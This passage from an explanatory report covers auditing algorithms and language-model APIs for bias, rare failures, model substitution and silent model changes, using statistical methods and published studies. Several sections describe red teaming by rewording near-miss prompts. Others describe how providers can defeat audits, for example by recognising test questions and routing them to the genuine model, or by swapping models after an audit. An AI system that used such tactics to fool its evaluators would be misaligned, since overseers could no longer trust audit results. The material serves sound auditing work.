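Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, learned much more from past records because they also knew what the developer had trained the system to predict. They studied a commercial tool that US health systems use to choose patients for a programme of extra care. A large academic hospital gave them records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. These included the insurance claims used as inputs, the tool's scores, and the patients' later diagnoses, test results and costs.

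The hospital automatically flagged patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of the flagged group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

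Although the tool did not use race as an input, its target explained the disparity. The developer had trained it to predict medical costs, which it did about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower because they received less care for the same illness. Predicted cost therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

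An investigator who checked the scores only against costs would have found little wrong, while checking them only against illness would have revealed the disparity but left the investigator to guess at its cause.

Obermeyer and colleagues also tested the explanation by training new models on the hospital's records, all in the same way and without race, but with different targets. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group were Black. When it was the number of chronic conditions, the figure was 26.7%. The researchers were intervening on their own models, not on the commercial tool. Their results show that the choice of target can produce a large disparity by itself, but not why Black patients receive less care. The researchers discuss poverty, distrust and discrimination by doctors as possible reasons.

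Selective labels were less of a problem here than with COMPAS, because the hospital kept health records on patients whether or not they entered the programme. The programme might have distorted the comparison by improving the health of those who entered it, but the researchers' checks ruled out a large effect.

### Local Law 144

Audits under New York City's Local Law 144 usually use much more limited records. According to Cen and Alur, the auditor is required to report only selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. For the 200 applicants in the CV example, it is 30% divided by 60%, or 0.5, well below the 0.8 that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. The ratio is 0.5 under both the experience rule and the sex-based rule, so an audit that meets only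 the law's minimum can't distinguish them.

For tools that give scores, the rules require auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, who work at an auditing firm, argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. If half the men and half the women score above the median of 0.5, but the employer invites only people above 0.8, all of whom are men, the audit would still report a perfect ratio of 1.

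The rules bar auditors from inferring an applicant's race or sex, so anyone who didn't state it is left out of that part of the analysis, and the people who remain may not be typical. The rules also allow an auditor to exclude data from certain periods if the published summary discloses this. In some circumstances an employer can rely on records from other employers that used the tool, though their applicants may be quite different from its own. Cen and Alur add that the rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

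Evidence on compliance is limited. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count by Groves and colleagues of nineteen published audits in the law's first six months. The count doesn't include how many employers use such tools and should have published an audit, though nineteen looks low for a city of New York's size. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino reviewed audits under the law while building compliance software. Their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), identifies problems with data requirements, demographic coverage, impact ratios and the reliability of the data.

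An audit of past records shows how real applicants fared. To explain a disparity, however, an auditor would need at least the applicants' CVs and form answers. To judge whether the rejections were mistakes, the auditor would need some evidence of how rejected applicants would have performed. The law's minimum requirements include neither. The law allows test data as a fallback, but producing it requires at least query access to the tool, as Cen and Alur note, and the rules don't specify how the auditor gets that access.

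## Measurement through an API

The file of past decisions could not show whether the CV tool was applying the experience rule or the sex-based rule. An investigator with the API can find out in two queries, one for a man and one for a woman, both with two years' experience and a mark of 6 on the skills test. The experience rule passes both, while the sex-based rule, which requires a 5 from men and an 8 from women, passes only the man.

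Choosing the inputs also lets an investigator test how the tool treats kinds of people who never applied. A few CVs from invented 61-year-olds would reveal a rule against over-60s, which the file could not show. The investigator can also send equal numbers of men and women, even if few women applied. Cen and Alur point out that an investigator can run such tests before any employer has used the tool.

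Invented CVs may not resemble real ones, so an investigator who wants to know how real applicants will fare has to start from a realistic pool of CVs.

### The gap and its standard error

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, write the demographic parity gap as a difference between two probabilities:

gap = P(pass | group A) − P(pass | group B)

Both probabilities refer to a particular population of inputs. If the applicants change, the gap can change too, even if the tool doesn't.

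An investigator estimates the gap from a sample, so the estimate will be off by some amount through chance alone. The standard error measures the typical size of that chance error. For *n* separate queries per group and pass rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, it is

SE = √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* )

Suppose an investigator takes 2,000 different CVs from one pool, puts "Emily" on a random half and "Lakisha" on the rest, and submits each CV once. The API returns scores, and the investigator counts anything above 0.5 as a pass. If 30% of the Emily CVs and 26% of the Lakisha CVs pass, the gap is 4 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0 points, which gives a z-score of about 2. If the name made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in 20. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 7.9 points, so the true effect could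 be negligible or about twice the measured gap.

Halving the standard error takes four times as many queries. Estimating this gap to within one point would take about 15,500 queries per group.

Because the investigator assigned the names at random, the 4-point difference measures the effect of the name on otherwise similar CVs. The demographic parity gap among real applicants can be quite different. Under the experience rule, the 200 applicants in the employer's file had a gap of 30 points, but changing the name on a CV would not have changed its result. To estimate the gap among applicants, an investigator would have to submit real men's and women's CVs unaltered.

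### Matched pairs

The investigator can get a much more precise answer by taking 1,000 CVs and submitting each of them twice, once under each name. Suppose the results are these:

| | Lakisha passes | Lakisha fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Emily passes** | 240 | 60 |
| **Emily fails** | 20 | 680 |

The pass rates are still 30% and 26%, and the investigator has still sent 2,000 queries. But the standard error now depends mainly on the pairs that disagree. With *b* disagreements one way, *c* the other way and *n* pairs in all, it is

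SE = √( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* ) / *n*

With 60 disagreements in one direction and 20 in the other, the standard error is about 0.9 points. The z-score rises to about 4.5, and the confidence interval narrows to between 2.3 and 5.7 points. A test using separate CVs for each group would need about 5,100 queries per group to reach the same precision.

Pairing helps because most of the variation in the results comes from the CVs. A strong CV passes and a weak one fails, whichever name is on it. If each name had separate CVs, those labelled Emily might be stronger by chance. Pairing puts both names on the same CVs, which removes this source of error.

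The method assumes that nothing except the name differs within a pair. The vendor must not update the tool between the two queries, so it makes sense to send them close together and vary which name goes first. The tool must also score each CV independently. If the vendor's software recognises the second CV as a duplicate and marks it down, any difference in scores may reflect the duplicate check rather than the name.

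If the tool always gives the same CV the same score, the name decided the outcome in all 80 pairs that disagreed, including the 20 in which Lakisha did better. If its scores vary by chance, some of those pairs would have disagreed anyway. Investigators can measure how often this happens by sending control pairs with the same name on both CVs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar check, comparing two samples from the same model. If 8% of the control pairs also disagree, the number of disagreements alone doesn't show that names matter, but the imbalance between 60 and 20 still does.

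### When a name is a poor stand-in

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tests five language models with name swaps and acknowledges that its design can't separate race from the social class that names also suggest. Using many names for each group reduces the influence of any one odd name, but it doesn't remove the effect of class if most of the names in a group suggest the same class. A small gap between groups is also ambiguous, since the model may treat the groups equally or the names may barely have signaled group membership to it.

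Name swaps are least informative when the tool gets information about group membership from something other than the name. If a vendor deleted every name before scoring, all 1,000 pairs would agree, but this would show only that the names did not affect the scores. The tool might still mark down applicants who went to a women's college or who write in a particular dialect. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence that models make racist decisions based on dialect alone, and that the prose of CVs reveals demographic identity even after the identifying details are removed.

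An investigator can't signal some characteristics, such as age, by changing an applicant's name. To make an applicant look 30 years older, the investigator has to change the graduation date and then either invent three decades of work or leave a gap, and both options change more than the applicant's apparent age.

### An audit as a hypothesis test

Before a measured gap can show that a tool breaks a rule, someone has to decide how large a gap is acceptable and who has to prove what. Cen and Alur propose treating the audit as a hypothesis test. They express a requirement as a function *g* of the tool *f*, with *g*(*f*) ≤ 0 meaning the tool complies. If the law allowed a gap of up to *η*, *g* would be the size of the gap minus *η*.

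The null hypothesis is what the auditor assumes unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it, and Cen and Alur compare it to a legal presumption. The burden of proof is on the auditor if the null is that the tool complies, and on the company if the null is that it doesn't. The threshold for rejecting the null reflects how much error the law allows. If the null is that the tool complies, a 5% threshold means accepting a chance of up to 5% of finding a compliant tool noncompliant.

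Suppose the law allows a gap of 5 points, and take the paired result of 4 points with a standard error of 0.9. At a 5% significance threshold, an auditor who presumes compliance would fail the tool only if the measured gap were above about 6.5 points, while one who presumes non-compliance would pass it only if the gap were below about 3.5 points. The measured gap lies between these cutoffs, so the tool passes under the first presumption and fails under the second. The range between the cutoffs would narrow with more queries, and would widen to about 1.7 to 8.3 points with separate CVs.

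Cen and Alur argue that if New York's Local Law 144 presumes compliance, employers have a reason to hand over as little data as they can, since weak evidence won't overturn the presumption. The city's rules require enough data to make the audit "statistically significant" but don't specify a null hypothesis. A test can reject a null hypothesis at a given significance level but can't confirm one. If the requirement is read literally, an auditor who presumes compliance might never be able to meet it for a tool that complies.

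Presuming non-compliance corresponds to what statisticians call an equivalence test, and Vohra and Ravikiran show how demanding it can be. They had models rank four applicants to try to rule out a penalty for Black applicants as large as 0.067 rank positions, the largest ranking penalty in an earlier study of charitable aid. For hiring, after adding 12,000 ranking slots, they could exclude any penalty above 0.052 positions. For loans and medical triage, they could exclude only penalties above 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so a penalty of 0.067 remained possible in both.

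Running many tests raises the risk of a false positive. An auditor who runs 14 independent tests at the 5% level has about a 51% chance of at least one statistically significant result even if no gap exists. A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here, that lowers it to about 0.36%.

### Answers that vary and questions that overlap

Repeating a query averages out the chance variation in a language model's answers, but this improves an estimate only up to a point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score into two parts. With *n* questions, each asked *K* times, it is

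variance = ( *V* + *W*/*K* ) / *n*

where *V* is how much the expected score differs between questions and *W* is how much answers to the same question vary. Repeats shrink only the second part. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Asking each question twice reduces the variance by a third, and asking it four times reduces it by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

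An investigator with 1,000 queries and plenty of CVs should therefore submit 1,000 different CVs once each. In Miller's example, this gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, compared with 2.2 points for submitting 250 CVs four times each.

Repeating queries is more useful in paired tests, because the quality of the CV cancels out and much of the remaining noise is chance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, studied the equivalent problem of comparing two models on the same questions. On a coding test with 164 questions, an unpaired comparison could reliably distinguish two models only if their scores differed by about 11 percentage points. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduced it to between 2 and 4.

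Investigators can also remove most of the randomness by setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. Miller advises against this unless the aim is to study the model at that setting. At temperature zero, the model picks its most likely answer. If the name "Lakisha" lowers the probability of a "yes" from 90% to 60%, the model still says "yes" to both CVs, so the pair shows no difference. A much smaller drop, from 51% to 49%, changes the answer to "no". Results at temperature zero are therefore a good guide to a product that runs at that setting, but may be a poor guide to one that doesn't.

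Error bars also have to allow for queries that resemble each other. If an investigator tests ten pairs of names on each of 100 CVs, the 1,000 results are not independent, because a CV that happens to be sensitive to names affects ten of them. The usual correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *m* is the number of pairs per CV and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same CV. With ten pairs per CV and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is about 1.7, and the z-score of 4.5 falls to 2.7.

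Real tests can need larger corrections. One reading test in Miller's paper has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and allowing for this tripled the standard error. On another test, with questions spread over many more passages, the standard error rose by only 10%. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a 2026 study by Messing found that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

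*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that even corrected standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups of related questions. Testing a hundred names on each of ten CVs is therefore a weak design, whatever formula the investigator applies.

### What a clean run rules out

An investigator may test for a failure that should never happen, such as a chatbot giving instructions for making a nerve agent, and find none in *n* random queries. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, of almost exactly 3/*n*. For example, 3,000 queries without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to one in 1,000.

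If an investigator sends 3,000 queries and sees no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about three divided by the number of queries, or one in 1,000. For a system that answers a million queries a day, that limit allows up to 1,000 failures a day, though the true number could be zero. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take three million queries without a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models answer billions every day.

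The count also depends on what the investigator treats as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) repeats the multiplication under three definitions: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus any other answer that should have been a refusal, and both plus gibberish. If the software checking the answers misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

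The bound applies only to the distribution the investigator sampled from. Three thousand ordinary English queries without a failure reveal little about how the system responds in Zulu or to users who are trying to get past the safeguards. The queries must also be independent, so 100 rewordings of each of 30 questions don't count as 3,000 queries.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), who works at a security company's research lab, shows that a test run with no failures can be strong evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones. Kaur compares the hypothesis that the failure rate is some worrying figure with the hypothesis that it is half that. If the worrying figure is 1%, a run of 520 prompts with no failures shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If it is 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3.

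Jones and colleagues try to get around the limit by estimating the probability *p* that each test query produces the bad behaviour. A query that produces a refusal 999 times in 1,000 will usually look safe if an investigator sends it only once. They convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share that exceeds a given score falls in a roughly straight line as the score rises. They fit the line to the ten riskiest test queries and extend it to predict how risky the worst query in a much larger set would be. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

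Although a forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is imprecise, 900 queries without a failure give no such forecast. However, most of the experiments used log-probabilities, which many APIs don't return, and estimating small probabilities by repeated queries instead is expensive. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as real use.

### Searching for a failure

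When failures are rare, an investigator can search for them deliberately, which AI companies call red teaming. The investigator might start with requests that almost produced a forbidden answer, reword them, and keep the versions that get closer. One reproducible success proves that the system can fail in that way, even if a million random queries produce no failures.

The success rate of such a search does not estimate how often the system fails in ordinary use. If 40 out of 1,000 carefully written attacks succeed, the 4% rate applies only to those attacks, and ordinary users might cause the same failure once in a million queries or never. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann et al., 2026) distinguishes red teaming, which finds failures without estimating how common they are, from auditing, which tries to measure a defined property such as a gap between groups.

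A search that finds nothing can be useful evidence of safety if the searcher is good at telling safe systems from unsafe ones. In Kaur's example, a procedure breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails to break a system, the odds that the system is safe rise by a factor of nine, about as much as they would after 4,400 clean random prompts when the worrying failure rate is 0.1%. If the procedure also broke 90% of safe systems, a failed attempt would provide no evidence either way. These figures are illustrative, and finding the real ones for a given red team would require testing it on systems whose faults are already known. Company reports that give only the share of attacks that succeeded don't show how well the red team can tell safe systems from unsafe ones.

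### Choosing each query from the earlier answers

An investigator can also measure a gap with fewer queries by choosing each one based on the answers so far. Estimating a demographic parity gap to within *ε* by random sampling takes on the order of 1/*ε*² queries, or roughly 10,000 for an accuracy of one percentage point. Yan and Zhang studied when adaptive querying can require fewer.

Yan and Zhang's method assumes that the investigator knows what family of models the tool belongs to, such as those that add up weighted features and apply a cut-off. It starts with every model in the family as a candidate. After each answer, it discards the candidates that would have answered differently, then chooses the next query to narrow the range of possible gaps as much as it can. Once the largest and smallest gaps among the surviving candidates are within 2*ε* of each other, it reports the midpoint.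 Finding the best query exactly is computationally infeasible, so they also provide an approximate version.

The number of queries saved depends on how complicated the tool is. For a weighted sum of *d* features that follow a bell curve within each group, the best possible method needs roughly *d* or 1/*ε*² queries, whichever is smaller, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the CV tool uses 30 features, adaptive querying could avoid most of the 10,000 queries. But when a family of models is complex enough relative to the accuracy required, no method can do much better than random sampling in the worst case.

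Adaptive queries have another advantage, which Yan and Zhang call manipulation-proofness. After an audit by random sampling, a vendor could switch to a model that gives the same answers on the audited CVs but treats other applicants differently. After an audit by Yan and Zhang's method, every model in the family that matches the recorded answers has nearly the same gap, so the vendor can't change the gap much without contradicting an answer it has already given. This guarantee can require many more queries than a simple estimate, and it doesn't help if the vendor gave false answers during the audit.

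Language models are far too complex for the original method, so Hartmann and colleagues use small stand-in models instead. They measure the gap between groups in how well a system ranks positive examples above negative ones. In each round, they train two stand-ins to match the system's answers so far, one with the largest possible gap and one with the smallest, and then query the system on the texts where the two disagree most.

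In a test on a deliberately biased hate-speech detector, the method needed 144 queries on average to get within 0.02 of the true gap, while random sampling balanced across the groups needed 5,956. On GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model with a much smaller gap that had not been planted, the figures were 340 and 1,748. At a looser target of 0.05, they were 148 and 212, so the largest savings depended mainly on the planted bias and the strict target. Both tests relied on about 50,000 texts for which the investigators already knew the correct answers and the groups concerned. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) extends adaptive auditing of demographic parity to more than two groups.

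### From Gender Shades to language models

The best-known API audit is *Gender Shades* (2018), the study of gender-guessing programs by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that Le Merrer and colleagues cite. Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sent them to products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The set included about 270 darker-skinned women, so the standard error on the higher figure is only about 3 points, and chance can't explain the difference. Because the photographs showed different people rather than matched pairs, the study could not isolate skin colour from everything else that varied between the pictures.

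In the follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested newer versions of the same products on the same photographs. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for this group. The contrast suggests that public criticism had an effect, although the three original companies also knew by then what kind of test to expect. The results also support Stanford HAI's advice to audit continuously, since a single audit measures a system at only one point in time.

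In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the paired-CV method to 14 language models. They took 6,006 real US job adverts and wrote four pairs of applicant profiles for each, making 24,024 pairs. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. They set the temperature to zero and told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. The table gives the results for five of the models, where a positive gap means the model favoured White names.

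| Model | Share of "yes" | Gap, in points | 95% interval | Only White name passed | Only Black name passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 91% | +2.12 | +1.82 to +2.43 | 953 | 443 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 42% | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 | 1,460 | 2,183 |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 13% | −0.16 | −0.61 to +0.27 | 1,382 | 1,421 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 78% | −0.14 | −0.48 to +0.21 | 871 | 904 |
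| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 65% | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 | 511 | 895 |

The oldest model favoured White names by slightly more than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among large US employers. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, and seven of those results remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for multiple tests. The confidence intervals account for the fact that four pairs share each advert.

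Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that changes in training after 2023 caused it. The gaps in the newer models are solid evidence about those models under this prompt, but the reversal is weaker evidence of a general trend, because only one model represents 2023 and API queries can't show what in its training made it different.

GPT-oss-120b's average gap is close to zero, yet its answers differed within 2,803 pairs, nearly 12% of the total. The model said "yes" to only about 13% of profiles, so for more than two fifths of the White-named applicants it accepted, it rejected an otherwise identical applicant with a Black name. Almost as many disagreements went the other way, so they nearly cancel out in the average. Either individual names affect this model strongly, in both directions, or its answers vary even at temperature zero. The design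 didn't include control pairs with the same name on both profiles, which would have distinguished these explanations.

Vohra and Ravikiran got a different result a few months later, using 40,726 requests to five models. They asked for ratings and rankings as well as yes-or-no decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction. In hiring, the yes-or-no gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, and its interval included zero. These results don't refute the gaps Gao and colleagues found, because the two studies used different profiles and prompts and mostly different models, and Vohra and Ravikiran had only 12 basic profiles for each field.

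To check whether their test could detect bias, Vohra and Ravikiran also planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. Applicants gained 0.11 rank positions from being listed first, an effect at least comparable to any they found for race. An investigator who always listed the White applicant first could have reported this order effect as racial bias.

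## Inferring hidden facts from a system's replies

The hiring studies attribute each gap to a named model, such as GLM-5.1, and the attribution holds only if the API served that model. An investigator can partly check this from the replies. The investigator can also use them to detect that a model has changed, work out how wide its internal layers are and, less reliably, infer what its developer trained it on.

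What an investigator can infer depends heavily on whether the API returns log-probabilities or only text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tried 710 working endpoints (each is one provider's address for one model) on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Only 23% returned log-probabilities on request, and those covered only the 5 to 20 most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words).

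Asking a model what it is gives only weak evidence of its identity. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open models identity questions. The answers often gave the model's family and developer, but answers about its size or numerical precision were reliable less than 5% of the time. A system prompt telling the model to call itself Llama usually changed the name it gave.

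### Which model is being served

Meta, Alibaba and other developers publish the weights of some of their models, and many companies sell access to them. A seller can save money by serving a smaller model under the advertised name or by quantising the weights (storing each number less precisely). An investigator can run a trusted copy of the published weights and compare its replies with the API's. But even an honest seller's replies seldom match the copy's exactly. Cai and colleagues turned off random word choice and still found no exact matches between several commercial APIs and their own copies across 100 prompts.

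The comparison therefore has to be between two distributions of replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of observations could have come from the same source. The investigator sends the same prompts to both systems and computes

distance = E[*k*(*r*, *r*′)] + E[*k*(*a*, *a*′)] − 2E[*k*(*r*, *a*)]

Here *r* and *r*′ are two replies from the trusted copy to one prompt, *a* and *a*′ are two from the API, E is an average, and *k* counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. Suppose two trusted replies agree at 12 positions out of 50 on average, two API replies also agree at 12, but a trusted reply and an API reply agree at only 9. The distance is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6, whereas it would be about zero if both systems served the same model in the same way. To test whether chance could produce a 6,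 the investigator randomly splits all the replies into two groups, recomputes the distance, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times.

The test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% in simulations against quantised and watermarked models, using 25 prompts and about ten replies to each. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies selling four Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

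A failed test doesn't show what caused the failure. Perplexity's replies to the same prompt resembled one another more than the trusted replies did. A different model could produce this result, but so could the right model with a setting that makes word choice less random.

Providers who expect the test can also defeat it. Cai and colleagues considered a provider that sends only some requests to the cheaper model, or recognises well-known test questions and answers them with the real one. When a quantised model wrote 20% of the replies, the equality test flagged the API about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest provider. For smaller models, the detection rate was mostly below 20% even when every reply came from the quantised version. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than chance at distinguishing quantised text from the original, though earlier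 work had reported about 98% accuracy at distinguishing different models.

Quantisation changes a model's behaviour so little that failing to detect it may not matter to an investigator measuring a hiring gap, though it might matter more to customers who paid for the original model. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the original Llama-3 70B scored 78.17% and a quantised version scored 77.84%.

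Log-probabilities are much more sensitive to the weights, and Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence available from software. Checking them still requires a trusted copy of the model for comparison, so the method can't be used on models whose weights are secret. Log-probabilities also vary slightly between chips and software versions. Cai and colleagues suggest using hardware, with a sealed part of the processor certifying which model it is running. In their trial this reduced throughput by less than 3% under heavy load, but only the provider can install it.

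Tests can also flag honest providers, because they choose different temperatures, repetition penalties and default instructions, usually without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, recalibrated earlier tests not to flag such choices. With 200 requests, an adapted version of the equality test then had no power to detect a provider that substituted 10% of its replies.

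Its own method relies on a difference in pattern. The investigator runs the claimed model locally and calculates how surprising each API reply is under it:

*z* = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An unusual but legitimate setting tends to shift the whole batch of scores, while occasional model substitution adds a few outlying replies. The method first finds the temperature that centres the batch on zero, then counts the replies with *z* above 3. The threshold for that count is set by running the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. On 26 honest endpoints, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. The method caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, for under $0.16 in API charges.

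When an older release of the Qwen model, served from its developer's own platform, replaced 10% of replies under ordinary user settings, the method never detected the substitution. It detected the same release 69% of the time when another company served it. So detection can depend as much on how a provider runs the substitute as on which model the substitute is.

For closed models, investigators have to use the official API as the reference instead of a trusted copy of the model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 in places where the developer doesn't sell them. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 academic papers. At three of them, a model sold as Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 83.82% through Google's own API.

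Zhang and colleagues also used fingerprinting, which sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed to match the advertised model. They checked the method on endpoints they had set up themselves, so they knew which model each one ran. Fingerprinting reported a substitution 3% of the time when there was none, and missed a real one 5% of the time, compared with 18.7% for the equality test.

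Fingerprinting can only match a system to models in its database, so it gives better evidence that a system is not the claimed model than of which model it is. Two resellers' "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. That is a surprisingly small drop if the resellers were running a model that size. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a match as support for a claim about the model, not proof.

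### Whether the model has changed

An investigator can also compare an API's current replies with its earlier ones, which requires no trusted copy. The best-known early example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The first version of the paper reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse.

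Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model would score 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite". They tried 500 composite numbers and concluded that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". They argued that OpenAI's later training had changed the model's behaviour, but that there was no evidence that it had lost an ability.

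Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy on the balanced set fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite, so its score was close to the 50% it would have got by always answering "composite". The March version probably did more than guess "prime" every time, since that would also have scored 50%.

The choice of composites probably explains much of this disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes with no factor below 30, which are hard to spot. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. More than half of these are even, and the March version could apparently handle such easy cases.

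OpenAI had labelled the two snapshots as different versions, so the study examined how they differed. Catching an unannounced change requires continual testing, which is expensive with ordinary benchmarks. One project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because the testing cost $5 a day.

Chauvin and colleagues made monitoring cheap by using log-probabilities. They send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities that come with it. These fluctuate even when nobody has touched the model, because a provider processes each request alongside other customers' and may use different chips. The test therefore averages each token's log-probability over several requests and measures how far the averages have moved:

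*S* = average over tokens of | mean before − mean after |

Shuffling the requests between "before" and "after" shows how large *S* gets by chance. The evaluation used 58 altered versions of each of five open models, some with as little as one step of further training. The table reports AUC, the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

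| Method | What it reads | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | Text | 0.878 | $332 |
| Equality test | Text | 0.670 | $146 |
| Border inputs | Text, one token per query | 0.9 | $2.20 |

The last row comes from a later paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), which used a similar benchmark with more models. Its method is meant to get nearly the same sensitivity from text alone, using border inputs, which are prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, the model's answer to most prompts stays the same after a small change to its weights. But on a border input, the API sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change can make it return the same one every time. The investigator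 records 50 answers to each of five such prompts, and later needs only three new answers to each to check for a change.

Exact ties would be extremely rare if computers did not round the scores. Border inputs turned up on about three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints.

Both methods have found apparent changes in live products. Log-probability tracking flagged 37 changes across 189 endpoints in more than four months, and 34 of them affected open-weight models, whose users might expect stability. Two of the providers that Chauvin and colleagues contacted would not discuss the details, and two others didn't reply. Border inputs flagged eight of 53 endpoints in 23 days. The changelog of one provider, Together AI, independently confirms one of these eight cases, recording that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

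An alarm doesn't show what changed. The cause might be new weights, a new system prompt, or new hardware with no noticeable effect. A monitor is most useful for deciding when to repeat an audit. If the CV tool's vendor sold it through an API that returned log-probabilities, an investigator could run the 1,000 name pairs once and then pay a few cents a year for monitoring that shows when the result might be out of date.

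Providers can unintentionally make this kind of inference harder. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which raises the price of a one-token test.

### How large the model's layers are

Before a language model picks a token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The last step is a matrix multiplication:

*z* = *W h*

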